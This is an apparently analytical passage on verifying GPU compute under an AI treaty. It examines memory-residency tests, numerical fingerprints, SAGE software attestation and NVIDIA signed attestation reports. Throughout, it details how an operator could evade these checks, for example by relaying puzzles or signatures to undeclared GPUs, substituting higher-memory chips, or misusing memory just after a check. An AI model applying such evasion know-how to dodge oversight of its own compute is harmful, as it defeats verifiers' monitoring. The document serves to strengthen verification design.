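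Even if the conjecture is true, it may be too weak for a verifier who measures utilisation. The 2026 definition of security allows a cheating miner to outperform an honest one by any constant factor. In one known shortcut, a miner who doesn't need the product AB skips the subtraction, which took between 8% and 15% of the total time in the tests. The scheme also works only with exact arithmetic, so for now it suits models that run on integers and not ordinary training. Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem.

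Proofs of useful work could still help with compute accounting. The number of proofs is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications, so they would give the verifier a lower limit on the computation done, while adding little overhead to permitted work. But prohibited multiplications would also earn proofs, so the verifier could no longer count time spent on puzzles as time not spent on prohibited work. In the basic scheme, each proof includes the matrices A and B, so the verifier could compare a random sample of these matrices with the declared model. An operator who wants to keep its data secret could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing the matrices.

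The proofs do not identify the machine that did the work either. Mining networks do not require this, since they pay whoever finds a proof. Under a treaty, however, a rented GPU abroad could produce the proofs expected from a declared chip, using zeros in place of that chip's matrices.

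## Does a memory test show that this GPU held the data?

A rented GPU abroad can answer a computing puzzle because the operator only has to send it a few bytes. In the memory-residency test, the answer depends on a block of data so large that moving it takes noticeable time. Monfared and colleagues used a 60 GB block on an H100, which has 80 GB of HBM.

After placing the block in the GPU's memory, the verifier sends fresh nonces at a random moment. The GPU scrambles the block with a mask that depends on a nonce and, in one version, also on a numerical fingerprint of the GPU model. It then runs several copies of Argon2id (the memory-hard function from the hash search), mixing data from the block into each step. Argon2id reads memory in an unpredictable order, which makes it hard to fetch the right data ahead of time. The GPU hashes all the results into one digest and returns it.

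A correct answer on time suggests that 60 GB of the GPU's memory was not available for anything else at that moment.

### Why the data must be random

If the operator could rebuild the block from a 32-byte seed, it could erase the block, use the memory for other work, and regenerate the data when a challenge arrived. Perito and Tsudik describe this weakness in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, for an earlier scheme in which small sensors filled their memory from a seed sent by the verifier. GPUs generate pseudorandom numbers very fast, so regenerating the block could take little time.

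Truly random data almost certainly can't be stored in a much shorter form. There are 2ⁿ possible blocks of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ descriptions that are b bits shorter, so at most one block in 2ᵇ can have such a description. The chance of saving even 100 bytes is therefore at most one in 2⁸⁰⁰.

A short description of the data is harmless if expanding it takes longer than the verifier allows. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) formalises this condition. It requires that, for almost every random input x, no program of at most s bits can use x to produce, within t steps, a string that matches the correct data in all but a fraction δ of its bits. In a memory test, s corresponds to the memory that a cheating operator keeps and t to the time it has to answer. To cover nearly correct copies, the paper applies an error-correcting code to data that is hard to compress. Anyone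 who could produce a nearly correct copy could correct its errors, so producing one is about as hard as producing an exact copy.

Each GPU also needs a different block, since otherwise the operator could use one GPU's copy to pass the test for all of them. For 20,000 GPUs, the blocks total 1.2 million GB, which takes about 27 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second. The verifier can generate each block from a secret seed and store only the seed, as long as the operator cannot work out the seed from the data. The test then relies on the strength of the random-number generator instead of the counting argument.

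Checking the answers takes more computation, because the digest depends on the block and the verifier has to repeat the calculation with its own copy. In *SAGE* (2022), a scheme for verifying that a GPU runs a program unaltered, the verifier also computes every expected checksum itself. If the verifier challenged each of 20,000 GPUs once a minute and every calculation used the whole block, it would have to process 20,000 GB per second. It could instead time every answer but recompute only a random sample, as with the squaring chains.

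Another way to save effort is to ask about only part of the block. If a fraction f of the data is missing, t randomly chosen pieces include a missing one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

Perito and Tsudik use this formula for a sensor with 5,120 pieces of data. If 1% is missing, checking 512 pieces detects the loss about 99.4% of the time (they print 99.94%, apparently a slip). The formula depends on the fraction missing, not the total size, so checking 512 pieces would work equally well for 60 GB. But reading so little data takes almost no time, even from host memory, so a distant verifier could no longer tell where the data was.

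### The H100 experiment

Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements on an H100, comparing "hot" data in HBM with "cold" data in pinned host memory, which the GPU can read directly over PCIe. Answers from cold data took over 350 milliseconds longer, a gap that a verifier could see even over a long internet connection.

The gap is smaller than expected from the hardware figures. PCIe carries at most 64 GB per second in one direction on an H100, so fetching 60 GB should add at least 920 milliseconds. If the true gap was close to 350 milliseconds, no more than about 23 GB can have crossed the link. The hash may have read only part of the block, and Monfared and colleagues don't state how much it reads. A sound test must either read the whole block or use the nonce to choose which parts to read, because the operator could safely discard any part that the hash never uses.

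A clean separation in 550 measurements doesn't rule out rare errors. If all 550 had been honest answers and none had been late, the true rate of late answers could be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. With 20,000 GPUs each checked once a minute, that would mean up to 144,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would need a much longer trial on working clusters before treating a single late answer as a violation.

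The researchers then ran language models beside the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, has about 72 billion parameters, which need about 36 GB at four bits each or 144 GB at 16 bits. The block leaves only 20 GB free, so part of it moved to host memory, and the answers came visibly later than with smaller models. An operator could instead keep the block in HBM and move part of the model out. Monfared and colleagues argue that this would slow the model enough to deter cheating, but in their experiment part of the block moved instead.

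The researchers also tested the method under remote execution and with "pre-touched" data, which the GPU accesses shortly before the challenge. Pre-touching made the answers faster, but they report that they could still clearly distinguish data in HBM from data elsewhere. If a verifier sets its time limit without pre-touching, an operator who pre-touches the data gains some extra time.

### A neighbouring GPU is much closer than host memory

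The experiment compared HBM with the slowest memory inside an ordinary server. A GPU can also read a neighbouring GPU's memory over NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. NVIDIA lists 3.35 TB per second for HBM on the fastest H100, 900 GB per second for NVLink and 128 GB per second for PCIe. The NVLink and PCIe figures combine both directions, so a GPU can fetch data at only half those rates.

NVIDIA also sells the Grace Hopper, which connects a GPU of the same generation to an ordinary processor at 900 GB per second. The GPU in such a machine can read host memory about as fast as it could read a neighbouring GPU's memory. The table gives the shortest possible time to read 60 GB at these peak speeds.

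| Location of the 60 GB | Peak speed towards the GPU | Time to read it | Extra time | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 18 ms | – | Yes |
| Neighbouring GPU, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 133 ms | 115 ms | No |
| Host memory on a Grace Hopper | 450 GB/s | 133 ms | 115 ms | No |
| Host memory, over PCIe | 64 GB/s | 938 ms | 920 ms | Yes |

A time limit halfway between the experiment's hot and cold answers would be about 175 milliseconds above the hot ones. Data read from a neighbouring GPU at peak speed would pass, since it adds only 115 milliseconds. Small reads at random positions usually run well below peak speed, so the real delay could be longer, but nobody has published a measurement. The verifier would also need a tighter allowance for network delay. A trusted clock close to the GPU would help. *SAGE* uses one, because its verifier runs in a protected area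 of the host's processor.

On the PCIe version of the H100, HBM delivers 2 TB per second, so an honest answer takes at least 30 milliseconds, compared with 18 on the faster version. A verifier that set one time limit long enough for both versions would give the faster one extra time.

### A second GPU with its own copy

A verifier cannot use timing to detect a neighbouring GPU that holds its own copy of the block and computes the whole answer. The neighbour reads the data from its own HBM as fast as the declared GPU would, and only the nonces and the digest travel between the machines during the test. The 60 GB has to cross a link only once, before the test begins.

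This takes up memory on the second GPU. If the verifier tests all declared GPUs at once, each with a different 60 GB block, an 80 GB GPU has no room for a neighbour's block as well as its own. The operator then needs undeclared hardware to free a declared GPU. Each block must fill more than half of a GPU's memory, because an 80 GB GPU could hold two 40 GB blocks. On-time answers from all the GPUs would together show that the operator controls a certain total amount of fast memory, but not which machines contain it.

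The operator could also have a GPU with more memory than it declared. The H200, a later version of the H100, has over 140 GB. An H200 presented as an H100 could hold the 60 GB block and still have more than 80 GB free. Perito and Tsudik note that software tests in general can't rule out modified hardware.

The 20 GB left free on an honest H100 is enough for a lot of work. It can hold a seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 14 GB. Training can also spread a larger model across many GPUs. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimiser's records. A model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 TB, and 1,000 GPUs with 20 GB free have 20 TB between them. Training would probably be slower with so little memory per GPU, but the memory test would not detect that training was happening.

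The test uses almost no computing time, so it leaves the tensor cores free between checks. The verifier could fill 79 GB of memory instead of 60 to leave less room for undeclared work, but then most declared work would not fit.

### When the verifier should check

An answer shows where the data was only at the time of the check. Between checks, an operator could overwrite the block and later restore it from host memory, which takes about a second over PCIe. The test can deter this only if the operator cannot predict when the next check will come.

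Monfared and colleagues draw each waiting time between checks uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds, with an average of 60 seconds. The longer the operator goes without a check, the more likely one is in the next few seconds. Just after a check, the chance of another within ten seconds is 10/120, or about 8%. After 100 seconds without a check, the next must come within 20 seconds, so the chance of one within ten seconds is 50%.

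A memoryless schedule avoids this by drawing the waiting times from an exponential distribution, which the solve times of the hash search also follow. With the same average wait of 60 seconds, the chance of a check within the next ten seconds is always 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 15%.

| Quiet time so far | Uniform schedule | Memoryless schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8% | 15% |
| 60 s | 17% | 15% |
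| 100 s | 50% | 15% |
| 110 s | 100% | 15% |

Monfared and colleagues considered exponential (memoryless) waits and found "no practical advantage" in them. They prefer uniform waits because these leave no long gaps for an operator to exploit. Memoryless waits exceed two minutes about 14% of the time, but an operator can exploit a long gap only if it knows it is in one. After two minutes without a test on a memoryless schedule, the risk of a test in the next ten seconds is still 15%.

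On the uniform schedule, the safest time to misuse the memory is just after a check. An operator who misused it only in the first ten seconds after each check would face about 31 checks per hour of misuse, compared with 60 on the memoryless schedule. If every check worked reliably, the checks would soon catch the operator at either rate, so the researchers' view is reasonable for long violations. For short violations, or when the verifier has to tolerate some late answers, the memoryless schedule is better, and it needs no more checks on average.

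### Proofs of secure erasure

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem on much smaller devices. In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier fills a device's memory with random data so that no malicious software can remain there. In Perito and Tsudik's simplest version, the device sends all the data back. Sending a hash instead would save bandwidth, but a dishonest device could compute an ordinary hash as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik use a keyed hash whose key is the last part of the random data, so the device cannot start the calculation until it has received everything. The nonce has the same role in the GPU test.

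If a device has to use all the data that a verifier sends to fill its memory, any software left on the device must take up memory that the data needs. In a test on a wireless sensor with about 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest keyed hash took another 28. The argument requires the verifier to know the device's total memory, and assumes that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device gets no outside help during the test. To rule out outside help for a GPU, the verifier would have to fill or disconnect the host's memory and every neighbouring GPU, which would also interrupt most declared work.

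*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) allows the device outside help but assumes that the help is slow to reach. The verifier fills the device's memory, then in each round asks for one randomly chosen piece of data and times the reply. A distant helper with unlimited computing power may advise the device between rounds, but advice sought during a round arrives too late.

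They also describe a version that starts from a short seed. The device uses the seed to compute a long list of labels, each a hash of earlier labels, and stores m of them. The pattern of dependencies is "depth-robust", so a device that discards some labels needs a long chain of hashes to recover many of those it lacks, which takes more time than a round allows. This saves sending the whole block but requires much more computation beforehand. If a cheating device has room for only M labels of w bits each, it passes r rounds with probability at most

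(M/m)ʳ + 2⁻ʷ

This bound holds for attackers who don't guess hash inputs or answers, and is slightly weaker for those who do. To leave less than a 0.1% chance that 6 KB of malicious software survives on a 100 KB device, the verifier needs 112 rounds, because 0.94¹¹² is about 0.001. For an operator who keeps 90% of a GPU's block, 66 rounds would be enough.

As with distance bounding, however, the time limit could not rule out help from a GPU in the next rack. In a data centre full of GPUs, a verifier therefore cannot assume that any helper is far away.

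### Proofs of space and replication

Proofs of space show that someone has set aside a certain amount of storage, and some cryptocurrencies use them in place of hash puzzles. A treaty verifier needs to know how much of that storage a cheater can avoid using. In *Tight Proofs of Space and Replication*, Fisch (2018) gives a construction that lets the verifier make this fraction as small as it likes, though smaller fractions require longer proofs. By contrast, Bursuc and colleagues cite an earlier erasure protocol whose security proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would be 2.5 GB on an H100.

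A proof of replication is for a customer who pays several servers to keep copies of the same file. *Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* considers servers that collude and keep only one copy between them. In its scheme, the customer prepares the copies with secret random numbers, so the servers can't produce one copy from another. A verifier gets the same protection by sending every GPU a different random block. It can then establish how much data the operator keeps without relying on precise timing, but it still needs timing to show that the data is in HBM.

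Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, explains that these proofs can show that a server has the data and has set aside the space, but not that it keeps the copies in a redundant form. For example, a server could encrypt all the copies with one key and store the key in a single place, so that losing the key would make every copy unreadable. Fisch instead proposes showing that a server gains no significant advantage from storing the data in a non-redundant form. He also notes that proofs of replication have to rely either on a time limit or on the assumption that storing the data is cheaper than recomputing it.

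In their "proofs of space-time", which show that someone stored data over a period, Moran and Orlov assume that a rational user will store the data because recomputing it would cost more. That is plausible for hard disks, where space is cheap, but less so for the HBM of a restricted AI chip. An operator who wants to train a prohibited model may value 60 GB of that memory far more than the electricity needed to recompute the data.

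## Can a chip be recognised by how it computes?

An H200 presented as an H100 can pass the memory test, and so can a second GPU with its own copy of the data. A verifier could exclude some of these substitutes if it could recognise a chip by its behaviour, without a secret key inside the chip. Researchers have tried two methods. Numerical fingerprinting uses the small rounding errors in a chip's answers. Software-based attestation has the chip run a checksum program tuned so closely to it that any change to the program makes it measurably slower.

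### Why one sum can have two answers

A trained neural network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different processors. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme give the example of an image classifier processing a picture of a shirt. Its confidence is 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor.

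The difference comes from the same rounding errors that complicate the matrix puzzle. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. Schlögl and colleagues show this by computing 7 + 4 − 5 in a toy format that keeps one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 first gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Computing 4 − 5 first gives −1, and adding that to 7 gives 6.

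Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. Szasz (2025) uses the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so adding the ones separately leaves 2⁵³ unchanged. Adding the ones together first gives 2, and the total is then 2⁵³ + 2, which is correct. Szasz builds sums like this into neural networks as detectors, so that a network can behave differently depending on where it runs.

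Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits this sum among many processors and then combines the parts. How it does this depends on the chip and the software library that manages the calculation.

### How stable the differences are

Schlögl and colleagues ran image-recognition networks on 75 platforms, 11 of which had GPUs. The same network and input produced up to 26 different outputs. No two GPU platforms shared an output, so the output identified which of the 11 had produced it. But a platform in this experiment is a combination of architecture, core count and memory size, so the result does not show that two cards of the same model would differ.

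The same GPU also gave different outputs for the same network and input in 39 of 99 cases. The researchers traced this to TensorFlow, the software they used, which has several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in these networks. Just before the first run, TensorFlow times each algorithm once and picks the fastest. Other traffic in the machine can change which one it picks. Across 33 runs of the same task, one P100, an older data-centre GPU, used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Moving a GPU to another host could also change the sequence.

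Even the stable differences came largely from the software's choice of algorithm. Two gaming cards, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, gave matching results until the last three convolutions, where the software chose a different algorithm for each card. Forcing both cards to use the same algorithm might have removed the difference.

Ordinary processors always reproduced their own outputs, but their fingerprints depended on how many cores were in use. With two cores, nine processor architectures formed five groups with distinct outputs. With 16 cores, they formed only three, because each core's share of the work was too small to use some of the special instructions that made the architectures' outputs differ.

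Changing the software alone can visibly change a network's output. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes specially made images that the same network might label "cat" with Intel's mathematics library and "dog" with NVIDIA's.

A verifier who compares fingerprints therefore has to fix the input, the library version and the algorithms. Otherwise an honest operator who installs an update will look like one who has swapped the hardware.

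### Identifying a model or a chip

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, use fingerprints to make a stolen AI model useless on unauthorised hardware. They scramble the model's parameters with a key derived from the hardware's fingerprint. One of their fingerprints consists of rounding errors, which are the same on all GPUs of one model running the same software version but change with the GPU model or the version. The paper says at one point that this method can single out individual devices, but a fingerprint shared by all those GPUs doesn't support that claim.

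Another reason to expect identical fingerprints is that two working chips of the same design, running the same program, perform the same operations in the same order and round each result by the same rules. Small manufacturing differences affect their speed and power consumption but not their numerical results.

Another fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU needs for a long series of additions. Clifford and colleagues print the counts in hexadecimal, and the table gives some of them in decimal.

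| Card | Chip design | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | GP102 | 467,200 to 467,967 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | TU102 | 301,657 |
| RTX 8000 | TU102 | 301,657 |
| RTX 3090 | GA102 | 309,338 |
| RTX A6000 | GA102 | 309,338 |
| A100 | – | 307,289 |

This fingerprint cannot even distinguish all GPU models. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, and the RTX A6000, a professional one, use the same chip design and give the same count. The count is also useless against an operator who controls the machine, because anyone who knows the right number for an A100 can report it.

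### Turning rounding errors into a key

Monfared and colleagues add a numerical fingerprint to their memory-residency test, to stop operators from answering with a different type of GPU. It works in three steps:

1. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input. It repeats them with the data grouped in different ways, so that NVIDIA's libraries choose different routines.
2. It collects the rounding deviations in a list and hashes the list to get a short identifier.
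3. It uses the identifier as the key for a mask, which it applies to the whole block of random data before the main hash calculation.

A GPU of a different model should get a different identifier, which would produce a different mask and a wrong final answer. Monfared and colleagues say that the fingerprint does not distinguish individual GPUs and call the method "not a secure binding". They cite Schlögl and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues as evidence that the deviations are stable. In their own evaluation, they report timings and overheads, but not how often the fingerprint matched on the right GPU model or failed to match on a wrong one.

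The fingerprint must be stable because the list is hashed, so a single changed bit makes an honest GPU fail. This could happen often if the software is free to choose its algorithms, since 39 of the 99 cases were unstable. But those cases involved convolutions, and the layers in the memory test are plain matrix multiplications, so the real failure rate could be much lower.

The fixed input is a more basic weakness, which Monfared and colleagues don't discuss. With the same input and software, every H100 produces the same identifier, so any other device that has stored it can pass as an H100. A sound test has to derive the input from the nonce so that the rounding errors change each round. The verifier then needs a GPU of the same model to work out the right answer.

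The floating-point version of the matrix puzzle already meets this condition if the verifier repeats the winning multiplication on its own GPU and compares every bit. The matrices are new each time, so the rounding errors in the product serve as a fingerprint that nobody could have stored in advance.

### What an exact imitation costs

Fresh inputs do not rule out simulation. Rounding follows fixed rules, so a different processor can reproduce every step exactly if it is programmed with those rules and the order of the additions. The rules are hard to keep secret because they are the same in every chip of a given model, and anyone who has one can study them.

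The remaining protection is the inefficiency of the imitation. Clifford and colleagues say that software can imitate differences in circuit design, but often orders of magnitude less efficiently per watt. They make this point about AI hardware in general and do not measure it for the rounding in tensor cores.

Suppose a simulation runs 100 times slower than the real chip. One multiplication in the matrix puzzle would then take about seven seconds instead of 0.07, a difference a verifier could easily see. But 100 devices running the simulation could share the multiplication and finish in about the same time as the real chip, so a deadline makes imitation expensive but doesn't prevent it.

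The slowdown from imitation also depends on how much of the work the operator has to simulate. If the fingerprint comes from a small calculation at the start of the test, the operator can simulate that part and do everything else at full speed. To make imitation slow, the verifier has to make the answer depend on rounding errors from the whole timed calculation.

### A checksum with no time to spare

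Software-based attestation, which began with small devices, relies on timing instead of rounding. In SWATT, published in 2004, an embedded device reads its memory in an unpredictable order and combines the contents into a checksum. Malicious software that has changed part of the memory must check every read and substitute the original contents where needed, and these extra checks delay the answer. However, SWATT covers the entire memory, which takes too long on larger computers.

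Pioneer, published in 2005, solves this problem by checking only its own code. Once the verifier knows that this small program is intact, the program can check and start other software. Pioneer's designers tuned it to the Pentium 4 processor, and later researchers adapted the idea to Windows computers in company networks.

*SAGE* brought it to a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA's A100, in 2023. The aim was to let a user run a program safely on a GPU even if an attacker had taken over the machine's software. One of its authors, Adrian Perrig, had also worked on SWATT and Pioneer. The central component is the verification function, which runs on the GPU as follows:

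1. The verifier sends a random challenge to each of the chip's 108 groups of processors, and every thread fills its registers with values derived from the challenge.
2. The current checksum determines which part of the program's own code the thread reads next. The thread adds what it reads to the checksum.
3. A read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. In the meantime the thread does shifts and additions that also change the checksum, so that the chip is never idle.
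4. After many repetitions, the GPU combines the results of all threads and returns one checksum.

The verifier calculates the checksum itself and accepts the GPU's answer only if it is correct and arrives in time. The verifier runs in an Intel enclave, a trusted execution environment on the host's processor, which an outside party checks first. The GPU and the enclave then agree on a shared key, relying on the fact that nobody else could have computed the checksum so quickly. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands that carry proof that the sender holds this key.

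According to *SAGE*, a user then knows that the GPU program is unmodified, started on the GPU and ran without interference, even if both the host and the GPU contain malicious software. The scheme also aims to keep the program and its data secret.

### The margin on the A100

In the main experiment, the verification function took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds, and used 99% of the chip's peak performance. The researchers set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. They then lengthened the 428-instruction loop by one instruction that does nothing. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they report is 0.4966.

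*SAGE* concludes that an attacker can't insert even one instruction without being detected. But the fastest altered run missed the time limit by only 0.2 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the normal variation between runs. A longer trial could well find altered runs that finish in time.

This small margin is also why the verifier has to be in the same machine. An ordinary internet connection adds tens of milliseconds, and that delay can easily vary by more than the margin. The link between host and GPU adds only about half a microsecond.

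The experiment also left out self-modifying code, which the scheme uses to defend against memory-copy attacks. *SWATT* and *Pioneer* had already described these attacks, in which an altered checksum program runs in one place and reads an intact copy of the original in another. It can then return the correct checksum for code that is not running. In *SAGE*, one instruction changes in every round according to the current checksum, so an attacker has to keep two copies up to date, which takes extra time.

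This defence works badly on the A100. The GPU keeps recent instructions in a cache, and a changed instruction takes effect only after the program has pushed the old version out. The loop therefore has to be very long, at 8,342 instructions, and the chip reaches only 75% of its peak performance. An attacker could hide work in the remaining quarter. The researchers filled this gap with an additional inner loop, but the verifier then needed 39 minutes on the Intel processor to check one answer, which they considered impractical. They have therefore not shown a practical program that has both the narrow margin and the defence against copying. They suggest that NVIDIA could solve the problem with an instruction that clears the cache.

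It is also hard to know whether the checksum program is the fastest possible. If a shorter program gives the same result, an attacker can use the time it saves. The 2022 version of *SAGE* argued that nobody could improve the program because it already ran at the chip's peak, but a program can keep a chip fully busy and still contain unnecessary instructions. The 2023 version is more careful and says that a provable guarantee would require a method by Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo. Their proofs, published in 2019, apply to an idealised computer in which every instruction takes the same time, and nobody has yet extended them to GPUs.

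### The assumption that nobody helps

All timing-based attestation assumes that the device gets no help from a faster one. *SAGE* requires the verifier to know the GPU's model, number of cores, memory architecture and clock speed. If an A100 ran just 1% faster than the verifier believed, and the program sped up by the same amount, the version with the extra instruction would take about 0.493 seconds and pass.

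For machines with several GPUs, *SAGE* proposes checking the most powerful one first and keeping it under control while checking the next, so that faster GPUs can't be used to help a slower one pass. This works only if the verifier knows about every GPU in the machine.

The scheme relies on network delay to expose remote helpers, with the recommendation that the checksum be short enough for the delay to stand out. The published settings allow too much time for this. An honest run finishes 2.3 milliseconds before the limit on average. An identical A100 100 km away would need only about one extra millisecond and would still pass about nine times out of ten. A newer, faster GPU could be much further away and still pass.

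*SAGE* can make these assumptions because its attacker does not own the machine. The 2023 version considers remote attackers who can change the software but not the hardware, and says this is realistic if the user or a trusted cloud company manages the machine. The 2022 version allows the attacker physical access, but still assumes the GPU chip can be trusted and requires the verifier to know the hardware. Under a treaty, however, the operator owns the machine and may have a reason to install a faster card or change the clock speed. The enclave is also a weak point, since Monfared and colleagues cite several successful attacks on Intel's enclaves.

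The method could still help a verifier who can inspect the machine and control its connections. Unlike the puzzles, it would then show that a chip with the expected speed was running the expected program at a certain moment.

### What an individual identity requires

*SAGE* uses no secrets in the hardware, because attackers have extracted such secrets before. As a result, any A100 with the same settings can give the same checksum in the same time. The shared key lets the verifier recognise the GPU that passed the check during that session, but not identify which A100 it is. If the operator swaps the card for another such A100 between sessions, the next check still succeeds.

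To recognise an individual chip, a verifier needs something that differs between chips of the same design. This can be a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip, or a physical irregularity that nobody can copy. Clifford and colleagues propose the second, called a physically unclonable function, as their strongest fingerprint. Their version uses SRAM, a type of memory found in most chips. When SRAM powers on, each cell settles on 0 or 1, depending on tiny manufacturing variations. The resulting pattern is largely the same each time a given chip powers on, and it differs from the pattern of every other chip.

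Reading this pattern on a GPU is difficult in practice. *SAGE* rejected similar methods as a source of random numbers because they require resetting the GPU or depend on things an attacker controls, such as the supply voltage. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, but a treaty operator always has such access.

If the GPU sends its pattern to the verifier through the operator's software, the operator can record the pattern and replay it from another machine, even if it is unique to that chip. The chip therefore has to keep the pattern secret, derive a key from it internally and sign the verifier's nonce with that key. The verifier also needs a trustworthy record of which key belongs to which chip, made before the operator received the chip.

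## What does a signed attestation report prove?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already contain the kind of secret key a verifier needs to recognise an individual chip. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a GPU can use its key to sign a report on its identity and firmware, a process called remote attestation. This report is much better evidence of which chip is answering than timing or rounding errors are. But it doesn't show how much the chip has computed, and an operator can have one chip sign the report while another solves the puzzle.

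### From the key in the chip to the signature

The holder of a private key can digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to an NVIDIA chip, so it has to start from something it accepts without further proof, called a root of trust. In NVIDIA's scheme, the verifier relies on two roots of trust. One is the secret inside the chip together with the chip's unchangeable start-up code, and the other is NVIDIA's own root key.

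NVIDIA publishes few details of the scheme. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver. It works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns a unique key into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed each piece of firmware before running it. It then mixes its fused secret with hashes of some of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key.
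3. The verifier collects five certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a public key. They form a chain from NVIDIA's root key, through keys for the GPU model and for production, to the chip's own key and finally the attestation key.
4. The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
5. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurements and data that identify its firmware and driver versions, signed with the attestation key.
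6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

*EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a platform for confidential AI, explains that the signed report also includes the nonce. An old report therefore can't be reused.

A "measurement" here is a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it changes completely if anyone alters that component. It does not record the chip's speed or load.

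Two of the five certificates come from the GPU. The driver supplies the other three, and the operator controls the driver. If the verifier accepted the driver's copy of the root certificate, an operator could create a root key and sign a chain of false certificates with it. The verification software therefore uses its own copy of the root certificate.

Trusting the report then requires trusting NVIDIA. Whoever holds its root key can certify a chip that does not exist, and the company also supplies the reference values and runs the revocation service. A cloud customer who rents NVIDIA hardware has more or less accepted this already. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would be relying on an American company's signature. It could not easily verify the chip's internals itself, since even Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two internal security processors produces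 the report.

A GPU can fail the comparison without having been tampered with. For example, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU, which then continues to work normally. The repair changes the measurements, and older drivers do not recognise the new values as legitimate, so attestation fails. A treaty verifier would need an agreed way to resolve such cases, ideally with a record of repairs that does not come from the operator alone.

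A failed attestation check does not lock the GPU. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU accepts work only after it is set to a "Ready" state, which according to NVIDIA the user or the user's management software must do explicitly. This suits a customer who wants to protect its data from a machine it doesn't trust, but an operator under a treaty has no reason to refuse its own GPU.

### What is missing from the report

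NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The contents of the report match "authentic" and "unmodified". "Operating as intended" is accurate only if it means that the system has the intended firmware. The table below shows this for a valid report with a fresh nonce.

| What the verifier wants to know | Does the GPU's report answer it? |
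|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU, and which one? | Yes, if its keys are still secret |
| Which firmware is it running? | Yes, for the measured parts |
| Is confidential-computing mode on? | Yes |
| Which program or AI model ran on it? | No |
| How busy was it, and for how long? | No |
| Where is it? | No |
| What other chips does the operator own? | No |

The identity alone lets a verifier count distinct GPUs. One GPU could answer four of io.net's hourly hash tests if they did not overlap, but it cannot sign reports with four different fused keys. A verifier who requests reports from 20,000 listed GPUs and receives 20,000 valid ones with different device certificates can conclude that the operator has access to that many genuine chips.

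The operator may have 5,000 more GPUs than the signed reports cover. A GPU that the verifier does not know about receives no challenge and signs nothing, and the other reports do not show that it is missing. The scheme also does not cover every kind of chip that could help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's confidential computing requires data-centre parts, so someone renting a consumer graphics card cannot use it. The paper adds that the signed measurements do not reveal where the machine is. A verifier who wants the location has to combine the chip's key with the delay measurements that export-control proposals use.

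Attestation of the processor can reveal something about the software. A confidential virtual machine is a software environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the computer cannot read it. The processor signs its own report, called a quote on Intel's systems, which includes measurements of the software the virtual machine started with. If that software was a fixed program that could run only one approved model, the quote would be strong evidence of what the machine was doing. But if it was a general-purpose operating system, the operator could have loaded any model afterwards.

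Even frequent reports don't show what the chip is computing. Hourly reports show that the chip was present and in the expected state 24 times a day, but it can train a prohibited model between reports, or even while it signs one. Confidential-computing mode makes such training harder for a verifier to detect, since the mode is designed to hide the work from everyone outside the protected environment. Monfared and colleagues observe that attestation tools do not reveal how anyone uses the resources, so they turned to puzzles.

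### A true report from the wrong machine

Suppose a verifier sends a nonce and a matrix puzzle to the address of a declared H100. The operator passes the nonce to that H100, which signs a report, but sends the puzzle to an H100 in another building, which solves it. The valid signature and correct answer show that a genuine, declared chip signed the report and that some device solved the puzzle, but the declared chip may have been training a model the whole time.

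The operator can also relay a signature from another GPU. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine H100, the operator can pass the challenge to an idle one, or to one that somebody else owns, and return its report as if it came from the machine the verifier contacted. The nonce does not prevent this, because the other chip signs it too.

Checking reports against a list of expected device keys prevents one chip's report from being substituted for another's, but the expected chip can still sign the report while a different machine does the work. To rule that out, the verifier has to tie the signature to the session in which the work takes place, so that only the machine doing the work can produce the signature.

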